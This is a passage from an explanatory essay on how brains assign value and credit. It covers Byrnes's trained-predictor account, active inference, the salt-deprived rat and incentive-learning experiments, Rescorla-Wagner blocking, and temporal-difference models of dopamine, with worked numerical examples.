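If predicted reward counted for too much, people would believe whatever they wanted to be true. Byrnes points out that we don't spend all day checking our wallets, expecting to find them full of thousand-dollar bills. He also imagines being handed a surprise gift in an unmarked box. If desire controlled belief, he would expect food when he was hungry and earplugs when he was in a loud room. Wishful thinking does happen, but much less reliably than that.

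Byrnes's solution in 2019 was to make reward a tiebreaker. When someone is only observing the world, the evidence rarely leaves two models exactly tied, so reward has little influence. But several incompatible predictions about a person's own actions could each be self-fulfilling. No evidence favours one beforehand, so reward can decide. He considered giving up the idea of a single contest for both belief and action, but the tiebreaker let him keep it.

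Rationalisations can be hard for evidence to correct. Byrnes imagines taking Emma's unattended lollipop because he is hungry and callous, then immediately thinking that she probably wants him to have it. The second explanation has an advantage because people have an innate drive to be well regarded. Evidence should rule it out, but the only evidence is his memory of what he did, and the flattering explanation had already influenced that memory as it formed. He could therefore keep rationalising like this for years without being found out.

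The traveller could make a similar mistake about what upset her stomach. If she had insisted on extra spice against her companion's advice, she might prefer to blame the tap water. But she can test that belief by drinking the water again, whereas she can only remember a past motive. Beliefs about the causes of bodily signals should therefore be easier to correct than beliefs about why one did something.

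### Preferences as expectations

*Active inference*, a theory developed chiefly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats wanting something as a way of expecting it. An animal tries to keep its sensations close to what it expects, either by revising the expectation or by acting to make it come true. On this view, a hungry animal eats because it expects to be well fed.

The theory measures surprise as −ln P(s | m), where P(s | m) is the probability that the animal's model m assigns to a sensory state s. Animals can't calculate this directly, so they reduce an upper limit on it called *free energy*. A preferred outcome is one with a high prior probability. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014) converts the return r from each outcome into such a probability with the softmax function, usually written as:

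P(s | m) = exp(β·r(s)) / Σ exp(β·r(s′))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes s′, and β determines how strongly a difference in return affects the probabilities. Suppose β is 1 and the traveller can end the morning either fed, with a return of 2, or hungry, with a return of 0. Her prior probabilities are then 0.88 for being fed and 0.12 for being hungry. The surprise is 0.13 if she is fed and 2.13 if she is hungry. This gap of 2 equals the difference in return, so avoiding surprise leads her to the same choice as seeking reward. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018) therefore equates the incentive value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability.

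In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) argue that explanations based on value are circular, because optimal behaviour maximises value and value is whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They add that it would be difficult to write down a reward function that explains why someone is reading their paper. They think describing preferences as prior beliefs avoids this circularity, because the theory can also explain where the beliefs come from. Experience shapes some of them, and natural selection may shape the rest by favouring some models over others.

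It is fair to criticize inferring an animal's rewards from its choices as circular. This criticism applies less to Keramati and Gutkin's theory, because researchers can measure how far a body is from its set points without watching what the animal chooses. The theory doesn't explain the set points, but they can come from evolution as easily as prior beliefs can.

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, showed in a simulation that expectations can replace reward in guiding behavior. A car has to park on a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. For 16 training trials, the program didn't control the car. It only learned how the car moved in a specially designed environment whose forces always carried it to the parking spot. When the program then took control in the ordinary environment,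 it kept the learned expectation that the car would end up at the spot, and it drove the car there to fulfill that expectation, even against a simulated wind.

But Friston and colleagues built the goal into the training environment and gave the program the correct form of the equations for the car's motion. Nobody arranges the world so that a hungry animal drifts towards food. The animal's most basic expectations would have to come from its genes, and the theory would then need something very like innate signals.

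A common objection is that an animal could avoid surprise by staying in a dark room. Friston and colleagues agree that this describes going to bed, but reply that the animal would soon enter surprising states such as dehydration or low blood sugar. This reply works only if the animal keeps treating thirst as surprising no matter how often it has been thirsty. They also describe rewards as simply sensory states that the animal visits often. This is hard to accept because it would make stomach pain a reward for someone who has it every day.

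### Belief and desire as separate machinery

Byrnes raises the same difficulty in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. People can want something without expecting it, or expect it without wanting it, and he has yet to find an account of active inference that deals with this sensibly. He also objects to its broad use of "prediction". A thermostat can count as predicting a constant temperature, but it doesn't forecast anything the way a weather computer does.

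Byrnes's best argument is that the brain gets different feedback from failed predictions than from failed actions. If the traveller expects a sour fruit and it turns out to be sweet, she has tasted what she should have predicted, and her brain can correct the error directly. But when an action leaves her with a stomach ache, she can't tell from the ache whether she should have chosen melon, asked for less spice or walked past the stall. Byrnes concludes that the brain needs at least partly different algorithms for learning predictions and learning actions, even if one equation can describe both.

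This is a good reason to expect separate learning rules, but it doesn't rule out active inference altogether. Friston and colleagues treat updating beliefs and choosing actions as two processes, and claim only that both serve the same objective.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single state can't be both a belief and a desire. According to active inference, a person reaches for a mug because the brain predicts that the hand is already there, and the muscles then make this true. For the prediction to survive, the brain has to give it high *precision*, or weight, and give less weight to the evidence that the hand is still by the person's side. But people monitor their hands while they reach, and they correct the movement if something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) repeats the objection, since speakers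 also monitor and correct their movements.

Yon and colleagues also note that some people with a drug addiction feel compelled to take a substance they expect to be unrewarding, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. Both are easier to explain if wanting and expecting are separate. Yon and colleagues think active inference could restore the distinction by separating predictions about the state of the world from predictions about possible actions, but this would only partly achieve the aim of explaining everything through prediction.

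Defenders have offered ways to keep the theory unified. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) starts from the idea that the brain gives some predictions, called "first priors", priority over others. *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. It defines desire as an inference from a person's general emotional state, and how that state is changing, to how much confidence to place in particular plans of action.

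Behaviour alone may not settle the dispute. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) shows that if an agent starts with no bias towards any action, active inference leads to the same policy as a form of reinforcement learning that seeks reward while keeping its choices varied. The dispute is then about the mechanism that produces those choices.

Attribution seems to require keeping beliefs and desires at least partly separate. The traveller has to predict that the fruit will hurt her and also want not to be hurt. If her preference for a painless stomach worked as a belief that evidence couldn't change, she would never learn what the fruit does. Active inference can avoid this by giving her one prediction about what follows from eating the fruit and another about how her stomach ought to feel, but those two predictions function as a belief and a desire.

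### What Byrnes took back

Byrnes later abandoned the single contest. In May 2020 he decided that a one-dimensional reward signal drives the selection of actions, as in standard reinforcement learning. He had been unsure about this when he first wrote the proposal, and had mostly avoided the word "reward". In later notes, some from June 2021, he moves reward selection to a very different mechanism in other parts of the brain and gives the three remaining tests something close to a veto. He also says that he wrote the proposal soon after he began learning about the brain, and that he would now present it as a disagreement with predictive theories rather than as a version of them that he liked.

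The remaining proposal is that models compete over what is true, with separate innate signals still helping to pick out causes. But Byrnes doesn't simulate this competition, give a rule for how much prominence a model gains from a correct prediction, or explain where new models come from. Without these details, we can't work out how many meals it would take to rule out the fruit as the cause, or whether so many small models would settle on an answer at all.

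Competition between models also failed to explain how the cortex comes to trigger bodily reactions in advance. For example, the traveller's stomach might turn when she only thinks of the fruit. Byrnes first proposed, in *Inner alignment in the brain*, that the cortex's predictions of these reactions fulfil themselves. On this account, after enough bad experiences with spiders, the cortex predicts a release of stress hormone whenever it detects one, and the model that makes the prediction also sends the commands that release the hormone.

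He then noticed that a model without those commands would predict the hormone just as well, because the innate circuits release it anyway. Similarly, you can predict that your limp arm will rise when someone else lifts it. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require the cortex to act.

His second explanation added a reward. If the cortex had already started a reaction when the innate circuits called for it, those circuits would release dopamine, so models that produced the reaction early would beat models that only expected it. Byrnes found this plausible from his own experience, since seeing a spider is bad but being caught off guard by one is worse. He later gave up this explanation in favour of the trained predictors.

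## Predictors that connect the world-model to innate circuits

The traveller feels sick just thinking of the fruit. In Byrnes's later account, the cortex represents the fruit but doesn't have to trigger this reaction itself. Other circuits receive the cortex's activity as input and have learned that nausea tends to follow this pattern. Byrnes calls these circuits thought assessors. Each is a *trained predictor* that learns to forecast one innate signal.

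### From a thought to a reaction

A *thought*, in Byrnes's sense, includes everything active in the world-model at a given moment, such as what the animal sees, remembers, is doing and plans to do next. Perhaps hundreds of trained predictors take this thought as input at once. One forecasts a salty taste, another goosebumps, another pain in the arm. Their forecasts go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where hardwired circuits combine them with information about the state of the body. These circuits set off reactions and send each predictor the value it should have forecast.

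They also send the cortex a signal that Byrnes calls *valence*, which indicates how strongly the brain favours or rejects the current thought. Positive valence keeps a thought going and, if the thought is a plan, puts it into action. Negative valence makes the cortex drop the thought and produce another.

One predictor forecasts valence. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes estimates that it takes up about a fifth of the rodent *extended striatum* (the striatum and several related structures, including part of the amygdala). The other predictors discussed here, which he calls *visceral*, each take up a tiny fraction of one per cent.

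Genes can fix where the sweetness predictor's output goes and what it means, even though learned concepts have no fixed location in the brain. They can then build a rule such as "if energy is low and a sweet taste is coming, favour the current thought". The rule doesn't need to refer to fruit, because the predictor learns which patterns in the cortex go with sweetness.

It also explains how the traveller can react to a fruit that isn't there. When her friend phones and offers to bring some round, the neurons for the fruit become active, the sweetness predictor responds, and her mouth waters. She couldn't have made it water just by deciding to. In a comment on *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes points out that imagining a salty cracker produces a little saliva, and fetching a real one works better. Each time someone imagines the cracker and then doesn't eat one, the predictor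 is corrected, so it responds less to imagining alone.

### One learning step

Byrnes describes this training as supervised learning, in which a system makes a guess, receives the right answer and adjusts itself. A simple rule that fits the description is:

p = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(s − p)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of feature i, and wᵢ is the weight the predictor gives that feature. p is the forecast, s is the signal that arrives a fraction of a second later, and α determines how fast the predictor learns.

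Suppose the traveller is back at the stall, alone this time, and about to bite her second fruit. Her sweetness predictor already gives some weight to several features from the day before, and α is 0.25.

| Feature | Activity | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This fruit | 1 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 0.35 |
| Biting | 1 | 0.10 | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| The stall | 1 | 0.10 | +0.15 | 0.25 |
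| Her companion | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The forecast is 0.4. The fruit turns out to be fully sweet (s = 1), so the error is 0.6, and each active feature gains 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. If the same situation came up again, the predictor would forecast 0.85.

The predictor's weight for the companion doesn't change because he wasn't there, but its weight for the stall rises as much as its weight for the fruit. The predictor can separate the stall from the fruit only if she sometimes encounters one without the other, as she did when she ate unsweetened nuts at the same stall. Even then, it learns signs as readily as causes. For example, the queasiness that comes before stomach pain is enough of a warning to prepare her body, but she can't tell from it what to stop eating.

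### When the innate circuit accepts a forecast

A forecast only a fraction of a second ahead has limited use. Byrnes extends its reach by letting the innate circuit switch between two modes. In *accept mode*, the circuit acts on the forecast and sends the same value back as the training signal. In *override mode*, it ignores the forecast and sends back its own value.

His example is the production of digestive enzymes. The innate circuit normally follows the forecast and triggers production of the amount predicted. If the traveller starts eating and doesn't have enough enzymes, the circuit overrides the forecast and triggers production of more. It also overrides the forecast and stops production if it has been triggering it for a long time and no food has come.

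Overrides train the predictor to produce the right value before the circuit has to supply it. In accept mode, the predictor doesn't change while the thought stays the same, because its output is compared with itself. When a new thought changes the forecast, the new value becomes the one the predictor should have given a moment earlier. This is the idea behind *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning.

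With this method, one lunch could be enough for the predictor to connect the thought "I'm getting lunch" with food. Byrnes says this thought is active both on the bus and at the first bite, so it may not take thousands of lunches for the forecast to move back from the bite to the bus ride.

Byrnes also applies the switch to a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. His drama teacher made him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. His terror lasted about 15 minutes, then suddenly vanished, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. Byrnes suggests that the innate circuits kept accepting the same forecast of danger until one overrode it because nothing had happened for so long, and that the resulting large error retrained the predictor. This fits the sudden change, but Byrnes chose the story because it fitted, and he says he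 has only run the algorithm in his head.

Valence works the same way. Someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater gets no warmer on the stairs. He keeps walking because the innate circuits use the forecast that the plan is good. Once the sweater is on, they override that forecast with a value based on actual warmth. They can also override the valence forecast because a visceral predictor has forecast something the body needs.

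### A reward predictor in a machine

DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program that Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, has a similar predictor. The program learns a world-model that compresses its observations into a *latent state*, a set of numbers whose meanings nobody chooses in advance. A small network predicts the reward from the latent state and is trained on the reward the game actually gives. Like a trained predictor in Byrnes's account, this network has to learn which patterns in its input help it predict.

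The program then practises by running the world-model forward for about 15 steps, predicting reward from each imagined state, and using these predictions to improve its choice of actions. Hafner and colleagues report that it learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples.

But DreamerV3 forecasts one reward, while Byrnes's account has separate forecasts for salt, sweetness and pain. DreamerV3 also has no innate circuit that weighs a forecast by what a body needs. A programmer could add a salt gauge to its inputs and make the reward depend on the reading, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The program could then learn that salt brings reward when the gauge is low, but only by getting salt at such a time. If salt had always lowered its reward before, nothing in its training would lead it to predict otherwise on the first day of a shortage.

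### Rats that sought a taste they had always hated

Rats can do better than this. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats to associate a metal lever with a disgusting taste. The lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a tube squirted a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Another lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

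After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals of a severe salt shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats had never been in this state, and they hadn't tasted the salt solution since the injection. When the salt lever first appeared, they went to it within seconds and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third.

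Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats the salt solution again. Reactions that indicate pleasure, such as sticking out the tongue, were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and disgust reactions fell by more than half. With free access to a weaker solution overnight, the rats drank 20.67 millilitres, compared with 2.67 normally. Once they had restored their salt balance, they became wary of the lever again, though less than before.

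The change was too specific to be general excitement, which should have affected the other levers as well. Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive. But the effect doesn't require a lever. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments in which rats short of salt drank a bitter or sour solution that had once been mixed with salt but no longer contained any.

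Oddly, the rats nibbled the lever even though it wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Byrnes thinks the experiment confuses rats, because in nature a rat gets salt water in its mouth by drinking it. An innate circuit that receives a promising forecast therefore boosts whatever the rat is thinking about, which is normally the action that led to the forecast. In this experiment, the rat happened to be thinking about the lever, so the circuit boosted that thought instead.

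### Thirsty rats that ignored the sugar water

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues found rats much less adaptable in what looks like a similar test. Dickinson and Dawson published the first versions in the late 1980s, and Dickinson later developed the work with Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices, so the rats could only go by what they already knew. Only the sugar water would have relieved their thirst, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

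Other rats first had sessions in which sugar water and pellets arrived from time to time, with no lever or chain in the cage. Some were hungry during these sessions and others were thirsty. All of them then learned to use the lever and chain while hungry, and took the test while thirsty. The rats that had drunk the sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, while those that had drunk it only when hungry showed no preference.

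Dickinson called this process *incentive learning*. An animal has to consume a reward in a particular bodily state to find out how good it is in that state. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who proposed something similar in 1949.

Shipley and Colwill later failed to reproduce the result. They had used more dilute sugar water, and their rats favoured the right response without any practice. Dickinson and Balleine tried the weaker solution and found the same. They suggested that it tastes enough like plain water for the rats to treat it as such, and every rat has drunk water when thirsty. If so, the rats had the necessary experience long before the experiment.

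### Two routes to a new value

Rats in one experiment seem to know that salt is good when they are short of it, but rats in the other don't know that sugar water is good when they are thirsty. Byrnes proposes that the results differ because a change in the body can affect behaviour through either a learned route or an innate one.

The learned route goes through the valence predictor. Thirst is part of the thought that this predictor takes as input, so after enough experience it can learn that the idea of drinking sugar water is especially good when the animal is thirsty. The simple rule above can learn this only if the combination of thirst and sugar water is a separate feature. If thirst and sugar water only had their own weights, the predictor would add them, and sugar water would raise the predicted valence by the same amount whether or not the animal was thirsty.

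The innate route goes through a visceral predictor, whose forecast can stay the same while the lever's valence changes. Suppose the salt lever produces a forecast of 0.9 for a salty taste, and an innate circuit multiplies this by −1 when the body has plenty of salt and by +1 when it has too little. The lever's valence then jumps from −0.9 to +0.9 as soon as the body runs short of salt. The valence predictor may still forecast something bad from the rat's past experience, but the innate circuit overrides it.

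*Reward Bases* uses a similar calculation to explain how dopamine responds to cues. The model learns a separate value for each kind of reward and multiplies it by a coefficient that falls when the animal no longer wants that reward. In one experiment, after the reward linked to a lever had lost value, the dopamine response to the lever was lower on the first trial, before the animal had received that reward again. Standard temporal-difference learning can't explain this drop because it changes a cue's value only after new experience, but *Reward Bases* can because its coefficient can change immediately.

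Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found something similar in rats that had eaten their fill. The dopamine released in response to a food cue dropped immediately, without any new pairings of the cue and the food. But this doesn't necessarily support the innate route, because rats often keep eating as they become full, which gives them many chances to learn what food is worth in that state. The salt experiment is better evidence because the shortage was new to the rats.

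Even so, Byrnes isn't certain that it was completely new. Ordinary rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt, and some of their food must have tasted slightly salty. Their valence predictors could have learned that salt is good during a shortage and applied that to a much stronger solution. He thinks this is less likely than the innate route but worth testing.

### Why delay might matter

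An innate circuit favours water when an animal is thirsty, but it didn't help the thirsty rats choose the lever. According to Byrnes, this is because no forecast of drinking reached the circuit in time. The rats' world-models included the fact that the lever leads to sugar water, but nothing connected this to the circuit while the rats were deciding.

He proposes that visceral forecasts fade quickly when a delay, a distraction or an extra step comes before the outcome, and that valence forecasts fade much more slowly. Someone whose crush is about to walk in and ask them out will find the idea exciting and feel their heart race. If the crush wants them to get a job first, the same hope can still motivate them to spell-check a cover letter two months later, but their heart won't race as they do it.

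The salt squirt came as the lever went back into the wall. Byrnes treats this as no delay, because the rat could learn to expect salt in the final instant of the eight seconds the lever was out, and then respond the same way when the lever first appeared. A rat that wanted sugar water had to press the lever, walk to a compartment called the *magazine*, and open a flap.

This flap provided the best evidence for his explanation, although Balleine hadn't set out to study it. In his 1992 experiment, rats that had learned to get food while hungry took a test when they were full. They kept pressing the lever eagerly but seldom opened the flap to the food. Rats that had learned while full and took the test hungry did the reverse, pressing slowly but opening the flap often. Without any incentive learning, hunger during the test affected how often the rats opened the flap but not how much they pressed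 the lever.

The flap may simply have smelled of food. But in 1995, Balleine and his colleagues examined the effect more systematically and found that incentive learning only slightly affected actions with almost immediate results, and had a larger effect on actions whose results took longer.

Dickinson and Nicholas's 1983 experiment seems at first to contradict Byrnes, because salt-deprived rats immediately pressed a lever more often, even though they would have had to walk to the drink. In simplified form, one group's lever had opened a door to salt water, while a door to plain water had opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the lever had opened the door to plain water and the door to salt water had opened by itself. Once deprived of salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often.

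The rats pressed the lever more if they had tasted more salt water during training, but it made no difference whether the lever had produced it. Byrnes suggests that the cage made the rats expect salt, and that pressing the lever was the obvious way to act on their enthusiasm. This fits his view that an innate circuit boosts whatever the animal is thinking about. It also shows how the circuit can motivate an action even if the salt isn't attributed to the right cause.

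Dickinson had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he felt thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. Byrnes takes this to mean that the distant prospect of watermelon affected Dickinson's valence predictor but hardly affected his nausea predictors.

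In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. After gagging, Dickinson would probably have felt his stomach churn at the idea of watermelon, so at least one visceral prediction can respond to a thought alone, contrary to what the first part of the story suggests. Perhaps the brain has several nausea predictors, some of which respond only to real sights and smells and then train the others. This is plausible but makes the theory harder to test, because almost any pattern of delays could fit some mixture of predictors.

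### A model that predicts the taste

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the salt experiment with a distinction from reinforcement learning. A *model-free* system stores a running estimate of how good each cue or action has been, while a *model-based* system uses knowledge of what leads to what. Computational theories had usually assumed that *Pavlovian* learning, in which an outcome follows a cue whatever the animal does, is model-free.

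A model-free system would have kept the rats away from the salt lever, because every experience with it had been bad. Dayan and Berridge therefore argue that the lever must have made the rats expect a salty taste specifically, not just something unpleasant. Ordinary model-based planning would also have failed if it used the taste's remembered value, because the rats had only bad memories of it. Their brains had to compute a new value from the expected taste and the body's new need.

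Robinson and Berridge express this change with a formula in which the value of a cue is roughly:

V = r + log κ + γV′

Here r is what the animal has learned about the cue, κ represents the current state of the brain and body, and γV′ is the discounted value of what comes next. If r is −2, V′ is zero and κ is 1, the lever is worth −2. If a salt shortage raises κ to 20, the lever is worth about +1, using natural logarithms. The formula doesn't explain why κ rises for the salt lever and not for the other two, so the brain still needs to know which lever predicts salt.

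Dayan and Berridge suggest that it could know this through *stimulus substitution*, Pavlov's idea that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory areas as the outcome. In their account, the animal can still tell the cue from the outcome. When a hungry rat learns that the arrival of another rat means food, it approaches and grooms the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

In their view, the thirsty rats failed because lever pressing is *instrumental*, meaning that the animal does it to get a result. Instrumental planning may rely on how good an outcome was in the past, so the rat has to taste the outcome again in its new state. Opening the flap is hard to explain under a strict version of this view, because it is also an instrumental action. But the flap could act as a Pavlovian cue for food, and Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that actions closer to an outcome adjust more readily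 when its value changes.

They also propose that long training can blur the expected outcome, which they call *defocusing*. An animal might come to expect "tasty food" instead of one particular food, and so keep working for that food even after it has made the animal ill. Dickinson's search for watermelon would fit this if he was expecting something juicy and pleasant, and only remembered the specific taste when he got close. Byrnes would explain the same walk by distance. Experiments could help separate the explanations by varying the amount of training while keeping the delay constant, then varying the delay with the amount of training fixed.

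The theories agree on much of what happened in the salt experiment. Both require a prediction of a specific taste and a circuit that assigns it value according to need. Byrnes mainly objects to calling the whole process "model-based". He thinks this lumps together a learned world-model, which can predict what would happen if you jumped in a lake, and an innate rule about salt, which makes no predictions. He also dislikes calling habits "model-free", because he thinks the cortex models habitual actions too.

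This dispute is partly about words, but the distinction matters for attribution. A learned model had to link the lever to salt, because rats aren't born knowing about levers. The link between salt and the body's need for it could be innate, as it is in Byrnes's account.

### What the account rules out

In an earlier essay on dopamine, Byrnes wrote that nearly any correlation between a dopamine neuron and an animal's behaviour would probably fit his theory. A reader objected that a good theory should also predict that some plausible patterns won't occur.

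Byrnes admitted that this part of the essay had problems. He replied that he had been contrasting his view with a 1990s theory in which dopamine carries a single learning signal, whereas experiments have found dozens. But he agreed that many other theories also allow for dozens, so finding dozens gives little reason to prefer his. He added that he has many more detailed opinions about these circuits but keeps most unpublished because he thinks they could help people build more capable AI without making it safer.

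The reader's criticism of the general picture is fair, and Byrnes himself ranks experiments like those with the salt and sugar water low as evidence about the brain, because several explanations usually fit the same behaviour. His claims about anatomy would be easier to prove wrong. He expects the central amygdala to contain dozens of small groups of neurons, each with its own innate targets and its own narrow training signal. Lischinsky and colleagues found two such groups in the amygdala that respond in very different situations and connect to different cells. This is encouraging but provides little evidence about how the groups learn. If a single shared signal trained all of them, Byrnes would have to give up the idea that each predictor learns from its own innate signal.

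## Dopamine as a prediction error, and how cues compete for credit

Dopamine is the obvious candidate for a single signal that could train every predictor. In the 1990s, researchers proposed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain send one error signal to large parts of the forebrain, and that this signal trains the brain's predictions of reward. They noticed that recordings from monkeys matched the errors in temporal-difference learning, which computer scientists had developed partly from psychologists' work on how animals learn. The psychologists' work also partly explains how a brain could choose between the fruit and the spice.

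### A shared error

Suppose a rat has learned that food follows a tone. An experimenter then adds a light that comes on with the tone. Food follows the tone and light again and again, but the rat learns little or nothing about the light. The psychologist Leon Kamin discovered this effect, known as *blocking*, in the late 1960s. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) explains that blocking ruled out the idea that animals simply associate whatever occurs close together in time.

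In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that accounts for blocking:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the *associative strength* of cue i, roughly how strongly the animal expects the outcome because of that cue, and ΔVᵢ is how much it changes on one trial. αᵢ is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, which is higher for a larger reward. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, so the part in brackets is the prediction error. The same rule, in different notation, trained the traveller's sweetness predictor.

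In the following example, αβ is 0.5 for both cues and the food is worth 1.

| Trial | Cues | Prediction | Error | Tone afterwards | Light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | Tone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | – |
| 3 | Tone | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | – |
| 4 | Tone | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.938 | – |
| 5 | Tone | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.969 | – |
| 6 | Tone and light | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.016 |

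After five trials the tone has a strength of about 0.97, so the light gains only about 0.016 when it joins the tone on the sixth. Together the two cues then predict the food perfectly, so the light gains nothing more. If the tone had also been new, each cue would have gained 0.5 on their first trial together.

The light gains so little because the rule subtracts the combined prediction of all the cues from the reward before it changes the strength of any of them. If the light's error were calculated only from its own strength of zero, that error would be 1 on the sixth trial, and the light would gain 0.5 whatever the tone predicted. Because the cues share one error, the part of the reward that one cue already predicts can't strengthen the others.

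Competition between cues can lower the strength of a cue that is still followed by food. Suppose a rat learns about the tone and the light separately until each has a strength of 1. When they come on together, the rat expects food worth 2 but gets the usual 1. The error is −1, so each cue loses 0.5.

This partly solves the problem of structural credit assignment. The traveller knows that the fruit is sweet. If the vendor sprinkles a new spice on it and it tastes just as sweet as before, there is almost no error, so the spice gets almost no credit. Her brain only has to send one number, the error, to whichever features are active, instead of comparing all the possible combinations of features.

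But the rule favours the cue the animal learned about earlier, which may not be the cause. If the traveller had bought other sweet things at the stall before she tried the fruit, the stall could block learning about the fruit until she came across one without the other. When two cues are new, the more noticeable one gains more credit. A pungent spice with an α of 0.8 would end up with four fifths of the credit and a mild fruit with an α of 0.2 would get one fifth, even if the fruit supplied all the sweetness.

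Changing the outcome can undo blocking. If the food doubles in value when the light first appears, the error on the sixth trial is about 1.03, and the light gains 0.52 instead of 0.016. Changing the food's sensory properties can also restore learning about the light, which is harder to explain if the error measures only the food's value.

Rescorla and Wagner's rule has other gaps. A rat that has often heard a tone without food is slower to learn when food begins to follow the tone. According to the rule, those earlier trials shouldn't matter, because the rat expected no food and got none, so there was no error to learn from. The rule also treats each trial as a single event, so it can't represent how long the rat waits between the tone and the food.

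### Adding time to the error

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which applies the same idea from moment to moment. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, used it to explain the activity of dopamine neurons. The program tries to estimate the value of each moment, meaning the total reward still to come:

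V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and E means the average over what might happen. γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. An animal that had to wait for all these rewards before checking its estimate would also have to remember which weights to change. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by comparing two successive estimates:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

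V̂ is the current estimate of V, and δ is the temporal-difference error. The error is positive if the reward that has just arrived, plus what the animal now expects, is more than it expected a moment ago. V̂ is the sum of the weights of all the active features, so the features share this error and compete for credit as the tone and the light did.

Suppose a light comes on without warning, and a drop of juice worth 1 follows after a short delay. For simplicity, γ is also 1.

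| Situation | Error when the light appears | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After training, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After training, no juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The light still produces an error after training because the animal can't predict when it will appear. Over repeated trials, value spreads back in small steps from the juice to the light. On the first trial, only the moment of the juice gains value. On the next, the moment just before the juice leads to something better than predicted, so that moment gains value too.

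In this simple version, credit moves back only one step per trial. If each step lasted one second, the traveller would need about 18,000 meals to connect her lunch with a stomach ache five hours later. Learning programs have ways to speed this up, and some researchers think the brain works backwards from outcomes instead.

The calculation also needs a record of how long ago each cue appeared. Schultz and colleagues assumed a separate signal for every time step after the light, each with its own weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of a stimulus for long periods.

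### From the juice to the light

Schultz had trained monkeys to touch a lever when a light came on, and rewarded them with a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons he recorded fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, they fired less than usual at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. These are the three patterns in the table.

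Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They responded to a small piece of apple much as they did to juice, but a puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts.

The prediction was surprisingly precise about time. In later recordings, juice that came half a second early or late produced a burst again. Firing also dipped at the usual time when the juice was late, but not when it was early. If the prediction had depended only on the time since the light, firing would have dipped in both cases, so the early juice must have cancelled the prediction.

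Dopamine responses don't match temporal-difference learning perfectly. In Schultz and colleagues' simulation, the program learned the timing of the reward well before any response moved to the earliest cue. Byrnes points out in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that in the actual experiments, the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice fades. This counts against the simplest version of the learning process, although the pattern after training still fits.

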